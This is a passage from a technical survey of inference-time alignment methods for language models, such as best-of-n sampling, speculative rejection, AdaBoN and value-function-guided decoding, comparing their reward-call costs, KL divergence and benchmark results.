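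These win rates are also optimistic, because the reward model that selects the response also scores the comparison, and any higher score counts as a win. If a rater instead chose with Bradley-Terry probabilities, and one standard deviation of reward equaled one unit on the Bradley-Terry scale, the rater would prefer the selected response about 81% of the time at *n* = 16, rather than 94%.

A judge whose preferences differ from the reward model's agrees with it even less often. In *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to compare best-of-3,840 with best-of-120. The larger sample should contain the response with the higher reward-model score 97% of the time (3,840 out of 3,960). GPT-4-Turbo preferred the response from the larger sample only 62.9% of the time, averaged over three language models. True quality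 can even fall at large *n*, as in an experiment with 25% label noise cited by Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, where best-of-n got worse beyond *n* = 16.

### Prompts with few possible answers

A base model gives the same answer repeatedly on short factual questions, so ties are common. Beirami and colleagues prove that in general both formulas are only upper bounds. Many earlier papers treated the KL formula as exact, as *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) also notes.

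Their smallest example is a model with two outputs, one good and one bad, each with probability one half. Best-of-n returns the bad one only when all *n* draws are bad, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. At *n* = 16 this almost never happens, so further calls add almost nothing. The KL divergence can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, but the formula gives 1.84 at *n* = 16 and keeps rising with *n*. The win rate can't exceed 75%, because the base model also gives the good output half the time and each resulting tie counts as half a win.

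For long responses the formulas are nearly exact. If no single response has a probability above δ, the KL formula is too high by at most 2*n*(*n* − 1)δ and the win rate formula by at most (*n* − 1)δ/2. With *n* = 64 and a δ of one in a million, the KL error is at most about 0.008 and the win rate error at most about 0.003 percentage points. But on "What is the capital of France?", the KL formula is noticeably too high by around *n* = 20. A developer can save reward calls on such prompts by storing the score of each distinct answer, though the base model still has to generate the duplicates.

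### The most reward that a given KL divergence allows

A policy with low KL divergence from the base model is more likely to keep that model's other abilities, so researchers often compare alignment methods at equal KL divergence. Best-of-n does very well in these comparisons. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) derives the highest win rate that any policy can reach at a given KL divergence, and best-of-n is always within one percentage point of it. The gap is widest at *n* = 2, where best-of-n wins 66.7% of the time and the best possible policy with the same KL divergence wins 67.6%.

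Win rate ignores how much better the winning response is. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive the corresponding limit for the reward itself. They start from the policy that maximises average reward minus λ times the KL divergence, which has a known form:

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}{Z(x)}$$

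where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \lambda \ln \frac{\pi_\lambda(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)} + \lambda \ln Z(x)$$

Averaging the right-hand side over the optimal policy's responses gives λ·KL(π_λ‖π_base) + λ ln *Z*. Averaging it over the base model's responses gives −λ·KL(π_base‖π_λ) + λ ln *Z*. The difference between these averages is the gain in reward:

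$$\text{gain} = \lambda\,\big[\text{KL}(\pi_\lambda \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}) + \text{KL}(\pi_{\text{base}} \,\|\, \pi_\lambda)\big]$$

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence. No policy with the same KL divergence from the base model can gain more reward than this.

If the reward is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the optimal policy raises the average reward by σ²/λ and leaves the spread unchanged. Each of the two KL divergences is then σ²/(2λ²), so the largest possible gain is σ√(2·KL). At the KL divergences of best-of-4, best-of-16 and best-of-64, this limit is 1.13, 1.92 and 2.52 standard deviations. Best-of-n gains 1.03, 1.77 and 2.34 standard deviations, or 91% to 93% of the limit.

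Earlier experiments found that reward grows roughly with the square root of KL divergence, and later theory proved that this rate is an upper bound for rewards without heavy tails. A normally distributed reward meets the bound exactly, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues go too far when they call the bound unachievable and say that their theorem disproves the square-root scaling. The scaling does fail for some other rewards. If each response scores 1 when good and 0 when bad, and half are already good, the average reward can rise by at most 0.5, whatever the KL divergence.

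They tested the limit on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter model and replying safely to harmful prompts with a 7-billion-parameter one. Best-of-n, with *n* from 1 to 10,000, lay on or near the limit at every KL divergence. PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement learning algorithms widely used in RLHF, achieved only a fraction of the possible gain, even though the researchers tried many settings and reported the best run. The agreement at the largest *n* is weaker evidence because they estimated the limit from 10,000 scored responses per prompt, and that estimate can't include any reward above the highest one sampled.

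A developer can estimate this limit before training anything. About 1,000 scored responses per prompt are usually enough. For 200 prompts, that takes 200,000 reward calls, which is easy with a small local reward model but infeasible with a slow judge.

Methods with equal KL divergence can also need very different numbers of reward calls. Best-of-10,000 has a KL divergence of only about 8.2, yet each answer takes 10,000 reward calls. A policy trained with PPO may gain less reward at every KL divergence and still be the better choice for a product that answers many queries, because it needs no reward calls after training.

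### Stopping at the first good response

With a fixed *n*, best-of-n generates and scores all *n* responses, even when the second is already excellent. Beirami and colleagues analyse an alternative called rewind-and-repeat, which draws responses one at a time and returns the first whose score reaches a threshold. If a base model response reaches the threshold with probability *w*, the method takes 1/*w* reward calls on average. Its win rate over the base model is 1 − *w*/2, and its KL divergence is ln(1/*w*).

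Rewind-and-repeat matches the 94.1% win rate of best-of-16 when *w* = 2/17, which takes 8.5 reward calls on average. In general, it needs an average of (*n* + 1)/2 calls to match best-of-*n*, so it saves nearly half of both the reward calls and the generated text. However, it drifts further from the base model, with a KL divergence of 2.14 instead of 1.84 when matching best-of-16. Beirami and colleagues conclude that best-of-*n* is better at a given KL divergence, while rewind-and-repeat is better at raising the reward for a given amount of computation.

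The saving is harder to get in practice. The system has to judge each response before requesting the next, and about 5% of requests would need more than 24 calls. The threshold also has to be at the right quantile of each prompt's reward distribution. A single threshold might accept almost every response to an easy prompt and almost none to a hard one. Finding the threshold for a new prompt means learning its reward distribution, which also takes reward calls.

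### AdaBoN: moving calls between prompts

Some prompts gain far more from extra samples than others. *AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2026) gives an example with two prompts and a reward of either 0 or 1. Each sample from the base model has a 95% chance of success on one prompt and a 5% chance on the other. Splitting 50 samples evenly gives an expected total reward of 1.72 out of 2. Giving each prompt ten samples first, then the other 30 to whichever prompt still has no success, raises the expected total to 1.87 with the same number of calls.

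Continuous rewards have no clear point of success, so AdaBoN estimates how much each prompt could still gain from more samples. In the main experiments, five prompts share a budget of 600 samples, an average of 120 each. The base model first writes 90 responses to every prompt, and the reward model scores them. For each prompt, the algorithm centers a bell curve on each of the 90 scores and adds the curves to get a smooth estimate of the reward distribution. It then simulates further draws from this estimate, without calling either model, and gives out the remaining 150 samples one at a time, each to the prompt with the highest expected improvement from another sample.

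Raman and colleagues prove that the expected best score rises by less with each added sample, whatever the reward distribution, so handing out samples one by one is guaranteed to find the best split if the estimated distributions are right. The method needs only two rounds of generation, and estimation takes less than a tenth of a second, so users would hardly notice the delay.

The AdaBoN paper compared the method's total reward on a batch of five prompts with that of an even split of the same budget, using 50 batches for each of 12 combinations of language model and reward model. AdaBoN's median win rate was between 54% and 62%, depending on the combination. It roughly matched even splits that used 20% more samples. Because the reward model scores each sample once, AdaBoN needs about a sixth fewer reward calls and about a sixth less generated text than those larger even splits.

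The improvement in quality is small because extra samples add little reward at this point. If rewards are normally distributed, going from 120 to 144 samples per prompt raises the expected highest reward by only about 0.06 standard deviations. The weakest result, 54%, came from a combination whose reward distributions mostly had long tails of bad responses and short tails of good ones, so extra samples were unlikely to produce a much better response. Larger batches helped because they offer more choice of where to move samples.

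AdaBoN's design also suits large budgets better than small ones. Its experiments covered 80 to 160 samples per prompt. With 16 per prompt, the same rule would estimate each prompt's reward distribution from 12 scores and leave four samples per prompt to reallocate between prompts. Raman and colleagues contrast their method with that of Damani and colleagues, who earlier targeted smaller budgets and larger batches by training an extra model to predict each prompt's gain.

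### Speculative rejection: dropping weak candidates early

A response often goes wrong in its first sentences. Sun and colleagues give the example of a request for help with stealing from someone's bank account. One response opens by saying never to do this, and another opens by explaining how hackers usually begin. The reward model scores the first opening at 2.92 and the second at −1.88. The finished responses score 8.19 and −0.50, in the same order, so generating the rest of the second response is a waste.

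Speculative rejection starts many more responses than the processor's memory could hold at full length. When the memory is nearly full, the reward model scores all the unfinished responses, and the algorithm drops the lowest-scoring half (or another chosen fraction). The rest continue until the memory fills again, and the cycle repeats until the remaining responses are finished. The user gets the finished response with the highest score.

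For one prompt with 1,000 responses, Sun and colleagues checked what the eventual best response had scored after 256 tokens. Dropping every response that scored lower at that point would have saved 85.5% of the tokens without changing the output. In practice this cut-off isn't known in advance, so a real system sometimes drops the response that would have won. Even so, with one pair of models, speculative rejection, which drops low-scoring responses before they are finished, reached a reward on one processor that best-of-n needed between 16 and 32 processors to match.

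Sun and colleagues also had GPT-4-Turbo compare the responses with those of best-of-120, the largest sample that fits on one processor.

| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-480 | 61.3% | 58.9% | 50.5% |
| Best-of-3,840 | 76.1% | 59.2% | 53.4% |
| Speculative rejection | 69.4% | 73.6% | 55.5% |

Speculative rejection beats best-of-3,840 by 14 points on one model and trails it by 7 on another. The table has no error bars, so it is uncertain which of these two methods is better, but speculative rejection is clearly better than best-of-120 on the two base models. The gains are smaller on the instruction-trained model. Sun and colleagues attribute this to its shorter responses, which leave time for fewer rounds of rejection.

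Dropping weak responses before they are finished saves generated tokens but can add reward calls. Suppose a system starts 1,024 responses and drops the lower-scoring half at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the full length. The reward model scores 1,024, 512, 256 and 128 unfinished responses, then the 64 finished ones, for a total of 1,984 calls. That is nearly twice the 1,024 calls that best-of-1,024 needs, although the system generates only 39% as much text. Dropping a smaller fraction each time is less likely to discard the best response but takes even more calls.

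That is a good trade when the reward model is small and runs on the same hardware, particularly as unfinished responses are quicker to score, but a bad one when each call carries a fixed fee. Some judges can't score unfinished responses at all; a test suite, for example, can't run half a program. Most reward models are also trained only on finished responses, so their scores for partial ones are rough. Sun and colleagues suggest scoring partial responses with a model trained to predict the final score instead.

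### Search guided by the reward tail

An opening with a lower average reward can also be worth keeping if the rewards of its completions vary more. Suppose two openings have completions with normally distributed rewards, the first with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the second with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. A single completion of the first is better on average. With four completions each, the expected best rewards are almost equal, at 2.03 for the first and 2.06 for the second. With 64 each, they are 3.34 and 4.69.

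Li, Qian and Mou build a search method on this effect in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026). They found that the full distribution of rewards is often lopsided, but its upper tail closely follows a normal curve. They take the top tenth of an opening's scores, fit a normal curve whose tail has the same mean and variance, and use it to predict the best score from a much larger sample. They argue that AdaBoN's smoothing method extrapolates poorly beyond the scores already seen, and propose using their own predictions instead to divide budgets between prompts. Poor extrapolation matters less in AdaBoN's own experiments, where three quarters of the samples go into the estimate.

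Their search works in four steps. With a budget of 1,000 responses for one prompt, the approximate numbers are as follows:

1. The language model writes 66 complete responses and the reward model scores them.
2. The algorithm keeps the first 100 tokens of the seven highest-scoring responses.
3. The language model completes each of these openings 66 times, and the algorithm predicts each opening's potential from the scores.
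4. The remaining budget, a little under half, goes to completing the most promising opening.

Each prediction uses only six or seven scores, a tenth of the 66, but that still seems to be enough for choosing between openings. Li and colleagues compared their rule with one that picks the opening with the highest average score, using AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition. With a 1-billion-parameter model and 500 responses per problem, the total reward was 91.2 with their rule and 61.5 with the average.

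With the same number of responses, the search uses as many reward calls as best-of-n but finds higher rewards. On the same test with 1,000 responses per problem, the totals were 120.2 for the search and 92.9 for best-of-n. The search also generates slightly less text because its completions share their openings. If responses average 1,000 tokens, this saves just under a tenth of the tokens.

Li and colleagues claim that the search can match best-of-n with half the budget, but the figures they give for this conflict with their other results. They report that on AIME 2024 the search reached a reward of 133.9 with 500 responses, while best-of-n reached 119.8 with 700, apparently using the same 1-billion-parameter model. But in the results already mentioned, best-of-n reached only 92.9 with 1,000 responses. It is implausible that its reward fell by more than a fifth as its budget grew, so the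 higher figures may come from a different test. The earlier results support the claim better, since the search reached 91.2 there with 500 responses.

The paper's theoretical guarantee is modest. In a simplified model where all rewards are normally distributed, the search with *N* responses provably does at least as well as best-of-n with *N*^(1+γ), for large enough budgets. The paper calls this a polynomial gain, but its formula caps γ at 1/8. For *N* = 1,000, the guarantee is therefore equivalent to best-of-n with at most about 2,400 responses. All these results also measure the reward model's score, even though the competition problems have known answers. A higher total reward doesn't necessarily mean more correct solutions.

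## Can a learned value function replace reward calls?

Speculative rejection has to score unfinished responses, which an ordinary reward model does only roughly. A value function is a model trained for that job. It takes a prompt and an unfinished response and predicts the reward that the finished response will get. The usual definition is an average over all the ways the base model might finish:

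$$V(x, y_{<t}) = \mathbb{E}_{y_{\ge t} \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}\big[\, r(x,y) \,\big]$$

A value function estimates the average reward of the responses that could follow from the tokens written so far, *y*_{<t}. If half of the possible completions score 3 and half score 1, the value is 2. A trained value function can steer generation without any reward calls, but training it requires scored responses, and it has to run repeatedly while the answer is being written.

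### From expected reward to the next token

At each step the base model gives every possible next token *v* a probability. Value guidance multiplies that probability by a factor that grows with the value of the response after *v* is added:

$$\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \; e^{V(x,\, y_{<t}v)/\lambda}$$

Suppose the base model gives two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, and their values are 1 and 2. With λ = 1, the guided probabilities are 36% and 64%. A smaller λ strengthens the guidance, so with λ = 0.5 they are 17% and 83%.

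This formula is only an approximation to the best policy. The policy that gains the most reward for its KL divergence multiplies the base model's probability of a *whole response* by e^{r/λ}. To get its probability for one token, we add up the probabilities of all the responses that continue with that token, which gives

$$\pi_\lambda(v \mid x, y_{<t}) = \pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \; \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\lambda} \mid x, y_{<t}v\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\lambda} \mid x, y_{<t}\big]}$$

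The exact factor therefore comes from the *soft value*

$$V_\lambda(x, y_{<t}) = \lambda \ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\lambda} \mid x, y_{<t}\big]$$

and not from the plain average. The soft value gives extra weight to the best completions. If the rewards of an opening's completions are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation *s*, the soft value is μ + *s*²/(2λ). Replacing it with μ does no harm when every candidate token leaves about the same spread of outcomes, or when λ is large compared with the spread. Otherwise it undervalues risky openings.

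*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the plain and soft values can rank two openings differently. The base model finishes the first opening with a reward of 6 half the time and −6 the other half, and always finishes the second with a reward of 4. The plain values are 0 and 4, which favours the second opening, although only the first can lead to the best response. The soft value of the first opening is 5.3 at λ = 1, about 4.0 at λ = 3 and 1.7 at λ = 10, while that of the second is always 4. The exact policy therefore favours the first opening when guidance is strong (small λ) and the second when it is weak.

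Rashid and colleagues conclude from this that a value function shouldn't depend on the base model, and that an opening should get the score of its best possible completion. That goes too far if KL divergence matters, because the expectation inside the soft value is taken over the base model's completions. As λ approaches zero, the soft value becomes roughly their best-completion score. The right value for an opening depends on how the rest of the response will be written, so the plain average is exactly right when guidance stops after the current token and the base model finishes alone.

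### Why fragments are hard to score

A method called ARGS skips the value function and, at every step, uses the ordinary reward model to score the fragment with each of the most likely next tokens added. This is simpler, but the Bradley-Terry loss only compares finished responses, so training doesn't determine the score of a fragment like "Cheating on an exam can", which might continue with "get you expelled" or with advice on hiding notes.

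Training the reward model on shortened pairs, so that it learns to prefer the start of each winner to the start of each loser, also fails. Rashid and colleagues show why with three comparisons. The best response beats a second response, and the second beats two poor ones that begin with the same words as the best. The shared opening therefore wins once and loses twice. A model trained on the shortened pairs gives it only a one-in-three chance of beating the second response's opening, because the score reflects how often responses in the data continue an opening badly.

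Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, argue that where a partial response is cut matters more than which model scores it. A language model's uncertainty about the next token, measured by the entropy of the next-token distribution, tends to be low in the middle of a phrase and high at the start of a new one, so they cut the text where this entropy passes a threshold. On a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, an ordinary reward model's scores for full responses agreed better with its scores at these cuts than with its scores at fixed lengths. Li and colleagues therefore use the reward model as an approximate value function at these cuts, without extra training.

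The dependable way to value a fragment is to let the base model finish it and score the result, ideally several times. This is also by far the most expensive. Take a 200-token answer and 20 candidate tokens at each step:

| Method | Reward calls | Value evaluations | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model scores every candidate fragment | 4,000 | 0 | 200 |
| Base model finishes every candidate once, reward model scores the results | 4,000 | 0 | about 398,000 |
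| Best-of-16 | 16 | 0 | 3,200 |
| Value function, one fragment at a time | 0 | 4,000 | 200 |
| Value function that scores all next tokens together | 0 | 200 | 200 |

A trained value function eliminates reward calls, but in its simplest form it must be evaluated as many times as the reward model would have been. The saving is large when each reward call requires a fee, a test suite run or a laboratory experiment. When the reward model is a network of the same size on the same machine, replacing 4,000 reward calls with 4,000 value evaluations saves no computation, and best-of-16 may well be faster. The last row requires a different kind of network, which Rashid and colleagues provide.

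### What it takes to train one

Mudgal and colleagues introduced the basic recipe under the name controlled decoding. As Rashid and colleagues describe it, the base model writes complete responses, a reward model scores them, and the value function learns to predict the final score from every unfinished stage. Training minimises

$$\sum_{t} \big( V_\theta(x, y_{<t}) - r(x,y) \big)^2$$

where θ stands for the function's parameters. Predicting the average is what minimises squared error, so with enough data this loss leads to the plain value defined above. No one has to judge the intermediate steps.

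One reward call on a 200-token response yields 200 training examples, one for each stage of the response, but all 200 carry the same label. If the response went wrong only in its last sentence, the loss also lowers the value of its good beginning, and only other responses with similar beginnings can correct this. The number of scored responses is therefore a better guide to how much the function can learn than the number of training examples.

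Value Augmented Sampling, by Han and colleagues (2024), also starts from scored responses of the base model but uses temporal-difference learning. The target for each stage is the value function's prediction one token later, except at the last stage, where the target is the actual reward. Over many updates, information from the end of the response spreads back to earlier stages. Using predictions as targets can reduce noise, because each prediction averages over many responses that passed through similar stages, but it can also spread the function's errors from one stage to the next.

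*Aligning Frozen LLMs by Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how many scored responses it takes to train a value function. It tested training sets of 1,024 to 8,192 responses. With 1,024 or 2,048, the value function worked best when it judged pieces of 32 or 64 tokens. With 4,096 or 8,192, it could usefully judge shorter pieces of 16 tokens. For a rough comparison, best-of-16 makes 8,192 reward calls in 512 requests, so a product with steady traffic would soon save as many calls as the largest training set used, while a one-off job might not.

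### Less generated text, or fewer reward calls?

Cascade reward sampling doesn't reduce reward calls, despite its place among these methods. It builds a response from the segments between two uncertain points, each at most about 32 tokens long:

1. The base model writes a candidate for the next segment.
2. The reward model scores the whole response so far, including the candidate.
3. If the score reaches a threshold, the segment stays. If it falls short by a gap *d*, the segment stays with probability e^{−d/β}, where a smaller β means a stricter test.
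4. After a rejection, the base model tries that segment again. The threshold rises as the response gets longer.

A bad segment therefore wastes a few dozen tokens instead of a whole response. Li and colleagues compared this with best-of-20 on two 7-billion-parameter models. The reward scores below come from the same reward model used for selection, and the independent ratings come from GPT-4.

| Model and method | Reward calls per response | Tokens generated | Minutes per 100 responses | Reward score | GPT-4 rating |
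|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B, best-of-20 | 20 | 2,560 | 235 | 7.65 | 5.80 |
| Llama-7B, cascade | 39 | 833 | 76 | 8.30 | 6.28 |
| Mistral-7B, best-of-20 | 20 | 2,560 | 237 | 7.61 | 7.45 |
| Mistral-7B, cascade | 27 | 548 | 48 | 12.49 | 7.65 |

On the Llama model, the cascade makes twice as many reward calls as best-of-20 and generates a third as much text. A fair comparison at equal reward calls would be with best-of-39, which the paper doesn't report. The unguided model averaged 5.80 and best-of-20 gained 1.85 points over it, so if rewards are normally distributed, best-of-39 should gain about 2.13 points and score roughly 7.9, still below the cascade's 8.30. The cascade therefore seems to use both reward calls and text more efficiently, though only by this reward model's measure. On Mistral, the reward score rises by nearly five points but GPT-4's rating rises by just 0.2, which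 suggests that much of the extra reward has little to do with quality.

The time saving also needs a correction, because it depends on the hardware. Both methods took about 0.055 seconds per generated token, whether they produced 2,560 tokens or 833, which suggests that the 20 responses of best-of-20 were generated one after another. A processor with enough memory can generate them in parallel, and a user would then wait not much longer than for a single response. The cascade can't do the same for one request, since each segment has to pass before the next begins. Li and colleagues list parallel processing as an unsolved difficulty. Their method saves computation either way.

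FaRMA, the method of Rashid and colleagues, reduces the number of value function evaluations. An ordinary value function scores one fragment at a time, so 20 candidates need 20 evaluations. FaRMA uses a network structured like a language model, which scores every token in the vocabulary at once, so it needs only one evaluation per step, however many candidates there are.

Its training differs as well. FaRMA alternates between two losses. One is the usual Bradley-Terry loss on complete pairs of responses. The other pulls the score of each fragment toward the highest score among its one-token extensions:

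$$V_\theta(x, y_{1:i}) = \max_{v} V_\theta(x, y_{1:i}v)$$

Applying this rule at every length passes the score of the best full response back to its opening words. To find that maximum, an ordinary value function would need one pass for each of the tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary, while FaRMA needs one pass in total. Training also requires no reward calls or responses from the base model. It uses human preference labels, which the developer would have bought for a reward model anyway. This makes it attractive to someone whose only budget is a fixed set of human labels.

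FaRMA is guaranteed never to rank the opening of the best response below another opening only if it has unlimited data and a perfectly flexible network. In practice, taking the maximum over many estimates tends to select tokens whose scores are too high by chance, and the training rule then passes that error back to the scores of earlier tokens.

Rashid and colleagues tested several methods on summaries of Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter model. A separate reward model scored 100 summaries per method.

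| Method | Language model passes per summary | Reward or value passes per summary | Minutes for 100 summaries | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | | | 2 | 0.98 |
| ARGS | 60 | 597 | 32 | 1.46 |
| Controlled decoding | 60 | 603 | 29 | 1.15 |
| Cascade reward sampling | 305 | 33 | 17 | 1.73 |
| FaRMA | 53 | 53 | 5 | 2.05 |
| DPO | | | 2 | 2.08 |

The standard errors are between 0.15 and 0.18. FaRMA is clearly better than controlled decoding and clearly faster than every other method that steers a frozen model. Its lead over cascade reward sampling is less than one and a half standard errors, and on 50 dialogues the cascade scored higher, with 1.92 against FaRMA's 1.80. The cascade was also limited by its target score, which was set to DPO's average. A higher target might have raised both its reward and its running time. Controlled decoding's gain over the base model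 is within the noise, but this is a single test of a rival team's version of the method.

Rashid and colleagues left best-of-n out of the comparison because cascade reward sampling had already beaten it elsewhere, so FaRMA's advantage over best-of-n is unmeasured. The indirect argument through cascade reward sampling is weak when the two methods in the middle are so close. DPO also matches FaRMA's reward without running a value function during generation, which weakens the case for FaRMA when the model's parameters can be changed.

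### Search with several value functions

When developers cannot access a model's parameters, they can use Iterative Reweight-then-Optimize (IRO), a method in which Zhang and colleagues train value functions to guide a search over the frozen model's outputs. In a typical setting, the base model starts 16 responses, writing a chunk of about 16 tokens for each. The value function scores all 16, and the search keeps the best four. The base model then continues each of these in four different ways, which brings the number back to 16. At the end, the reward model scores the finished responses, and the search returns the best one.

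So this method still makes 16 reward calls per answer, as many as best-of-16, and generates about as much text. The value function is meant to improve the final 16 candidates. Working in chunks also reduces the number of evaluations one value function needs for a 200-token answer from thousands to about 200. It also means the search doesn't need token probabilities from the base model, only the ability to continue a given piece of text.

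A single value function describes how the *unguided* model would finish. Once guidance is in place, the model finishes differently and the predictions are out of date. IRO therefore repeats the process. It generates new responses with the current guidance, scores them and trains a second value function on the results, and then a third. The guided policy uses all of them together:

$$\pi_t(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \; \exp\!\Big( \sum_{i=0}^{t-1} \frac{V_i(x, y_{<t}v)}{\beta_i} \Big)$$

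Improvement through this repetition can be gradual, as the risky opening with rewards of 6 and −6 shows. The first value function gives it 0. Guided by that function, the model almost always takes the branch that leads to 6, so the second function gives the risky opening nearly 6, while the safe opening stays at 4. With every β equal to 1, the totals after two functions are about 6 for the risky opening and 8 for the safe one. After three, both are about 12, and it would take a fourth to favor the risky opening. Zhang and colleagues stop after three because each further function uses memory and computing time.

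With 7-billion-parameter value functions, the method raised the length-corrected win rate of Meta's Llama 3 8B on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 30.7% to 43.8%, and that of the 70-billion-parameter version from 43.1% to 49.8%. The benchmark has 805 general instructions, and GPT-4 compares each response with one of its own. Three value functions also beat best-of-16 on both models. On 200 of the prompts, a reward model scored the search's response higher than best-of-n's 64% of the time when the search avoided keeping duplicate candidates. Without that rule the figure was 56%, which is not reliably different from 50% with only 200 prompts.

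The search also beat DPO on Reddit summaries, by 14 points of win rate for a 1-billion-parameter model. For a 6.9-billion-parameter model guided by the same small value functions, the lead was 2 points on 300 summaries, which is too small to mean much.

These comparisons hold the amount of text generated per answer equal but don't count the reward calls made during training. As the algorithm is written, every training response in the second and third rounds comes from a full guided search, which ends with the reward model scoring 16 candidates to select the best. With 4,096 prompts per round, the first round takes 4,096 calls and each later round about 65,500, for a total of about 135,000. A developer with an expensive judge could skip the final selection during training and score one response per prompt, but would then train on somewhat worse examples.

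Zhang and colleagues also prove that their search can match best-of-n with exponentially fewer tokens. By their formula, best-of-n would need about 70 trillion times as many tokens for a 200-token answer built in 16-token chunks with 16 candidates per chunk. The number is so large because the proof requires finding the single best of all possible responses, and assumes that the base model picks tokens uniformly at random and that value functions make no mistakes. The proof does explain why the search needs fewer tokens, since a search that can discard a bad chunk doesn't have to get every chunk right in one attempt, but it gives little indication of the size of the gain with real models.

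### Agents: choosing between unfinished runs

An agent's answer is a sequence of actions, such as searches and clicks, and the reward may come only after the last one. An early mistake can waste every action that follows, so predicting the final reward should be more useful here than for a short piece of text. In *Agentic Monte Carlo*, Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to agents built on models available only through a paid API.

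The method starts 15 runs of the same task. At one or two chosen steps, it uses a value function to give each run a weight proportional to e^{(R + V_λ)/λ}, where *R* is the reward already earned and V_λ is the soft value of what is still to come. It then draws 15 runs from the current ones in proportion to these weights, so weak runs tend to disappear and strong ones continue as several copies. If the soft value is exact, the outcome approaches the reward-tilted distribution as the number of runs grows.

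In one shopping example, by step 6 the agent has found a product page that partly matches the request. The value function gives this state 0.6, and the run ends with a full reward of 1. In another run of the same task, the agent is back at the search page by step 6. The value function gives that state 0.1, and the final reward is 0.

The trained function predicts the plain sum of future rewards, not the soft value. Hwang and colleagues compared the two targets in one setting, using three runs per state to estimate the soft value. The plain target scored 0.347 and the soft one 0.332, a difference well within the experiment's error. Three runs are too few to estimate an exponential average well, so the result shows only that a crude estimate of the soft value brought no benefit.

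The experiments used three environments. In WebShop, the agent must buy a product that fits a description. In SciWorld, it does simple science experiments in a text simulation, and in TextCraft, it builds items from Minecraft recipes. Each score is the highest environment reward among the 15 runs. The middle column shows results for the same procedure with an untrained value estimate, which the researchers got by prompting a language model to rate the state.

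| Environment and agent model | Best-of-15 | Untrained value estimate | Trained value function |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-11B | 0.562 | 0.556 | 0.625 |
| WebShop, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.403 | 0.418 | 0.488 |
| WebShop, GPT-5.1 | 0.519 | 0.522 | 0.543 |
| SciWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.311 | 0.305 | 0.347 |
| SciWorld, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.616 | 0.640 | 0.673 |
| SciWorld, GPT-5.1 | 0.533 | 0.506 | 0.597 |
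| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-11B | 0.296 | 0.296 | 0.543 |
| TextCraft, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.728 | 0.765 | 0.852 |
| TextCraft, GPT-5.1 | 0.889 | 0.815 | 0.790 |

The untrained estimate beat best-of-15 in four cases, lost in four and tied in one, as one would expect from a rating with little information in it. The trained function beat best-of-15 in eight of the nine cases. In most cases it did about as well as best-of-20 with a quarter fewer runs, but as with IRO, the final choice still uses 15 rewards. A real shopping agent has no such score for its purchases, so it would have to choose by the value function's weights, a method these results don't test.

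One likely cause of the loss on TextCraft with GPT-5.1 is that resampling can discard the best run, even though it improves the average run. Suppose one run is certain to succeed, another is certain to fail, and the value function is perfect. Best-of-two always succeeds, but resampling with λ = 1 gives the runs weights of 73% and 27%, so both draws land on the failing run 7% of the time. Losing the best run hurts most when the agent already succeeds often.

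The other explanation is the training data. TextCraft had only 44 training tasks. The researchers ran each one eight times and kept only the best attempt, so 352 scored runs became 44. With an agent as strong as GPT-5.1, most of those 44 must have been successes, which leaves the function few failures to learn from. Hwang and colleagues also blame the lack of variety in these runs. By comparison, 1,400 of about 4,200 scored runs remained for WebShop, and 1,100 of about 3,300 for SciWorld.

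Choosing when to resample also took scored runs, because the researchers found the best steps by trying different schedules, and each trial required more runs. The best choice was step 6 in WebShop, steps 4 and 12 in SciWorld, and step 4 in TextCraft. An automatic rule that resamples when the weights become too uneven avoided this search, but it did slightly worse and had to evaluate every step.

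Best-of-Q ranks single actions instead of whole runs. The agent's model proposes several next actions, a learned Q-function (a value function that also takes the proposed action as input) scores each one, and the agent carries out the highest-scoring action. Resampling has to copy a run halfway through, which is easy in a simulation but often impossible on a live website, where an order can't be duplicated or taken back. Best-of-Q avoids this problem by ranking actions before the agent takes any of them. However, it relies on the Q-function at every step and has no pool of finished runs from which to choose a good one at the end.

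### When the predictions go wrong

A value function trained on too few scored responses does more damage when a search relies on it more heavily. The advantage of Zhang and colleagues' first value function shrank as they gave the search more candidates, probably because there were more chances for a candidate to get a high value by mistake. Their later functions, trained on the guided responses, corrected this. Judging longer pieces of a response also helps when data are scarce. As the pieces approach the length of the whole response, the search becomes best-of-n, so a cautious developer can start with whole responses and shorten the pieces as scored responses accumulate.

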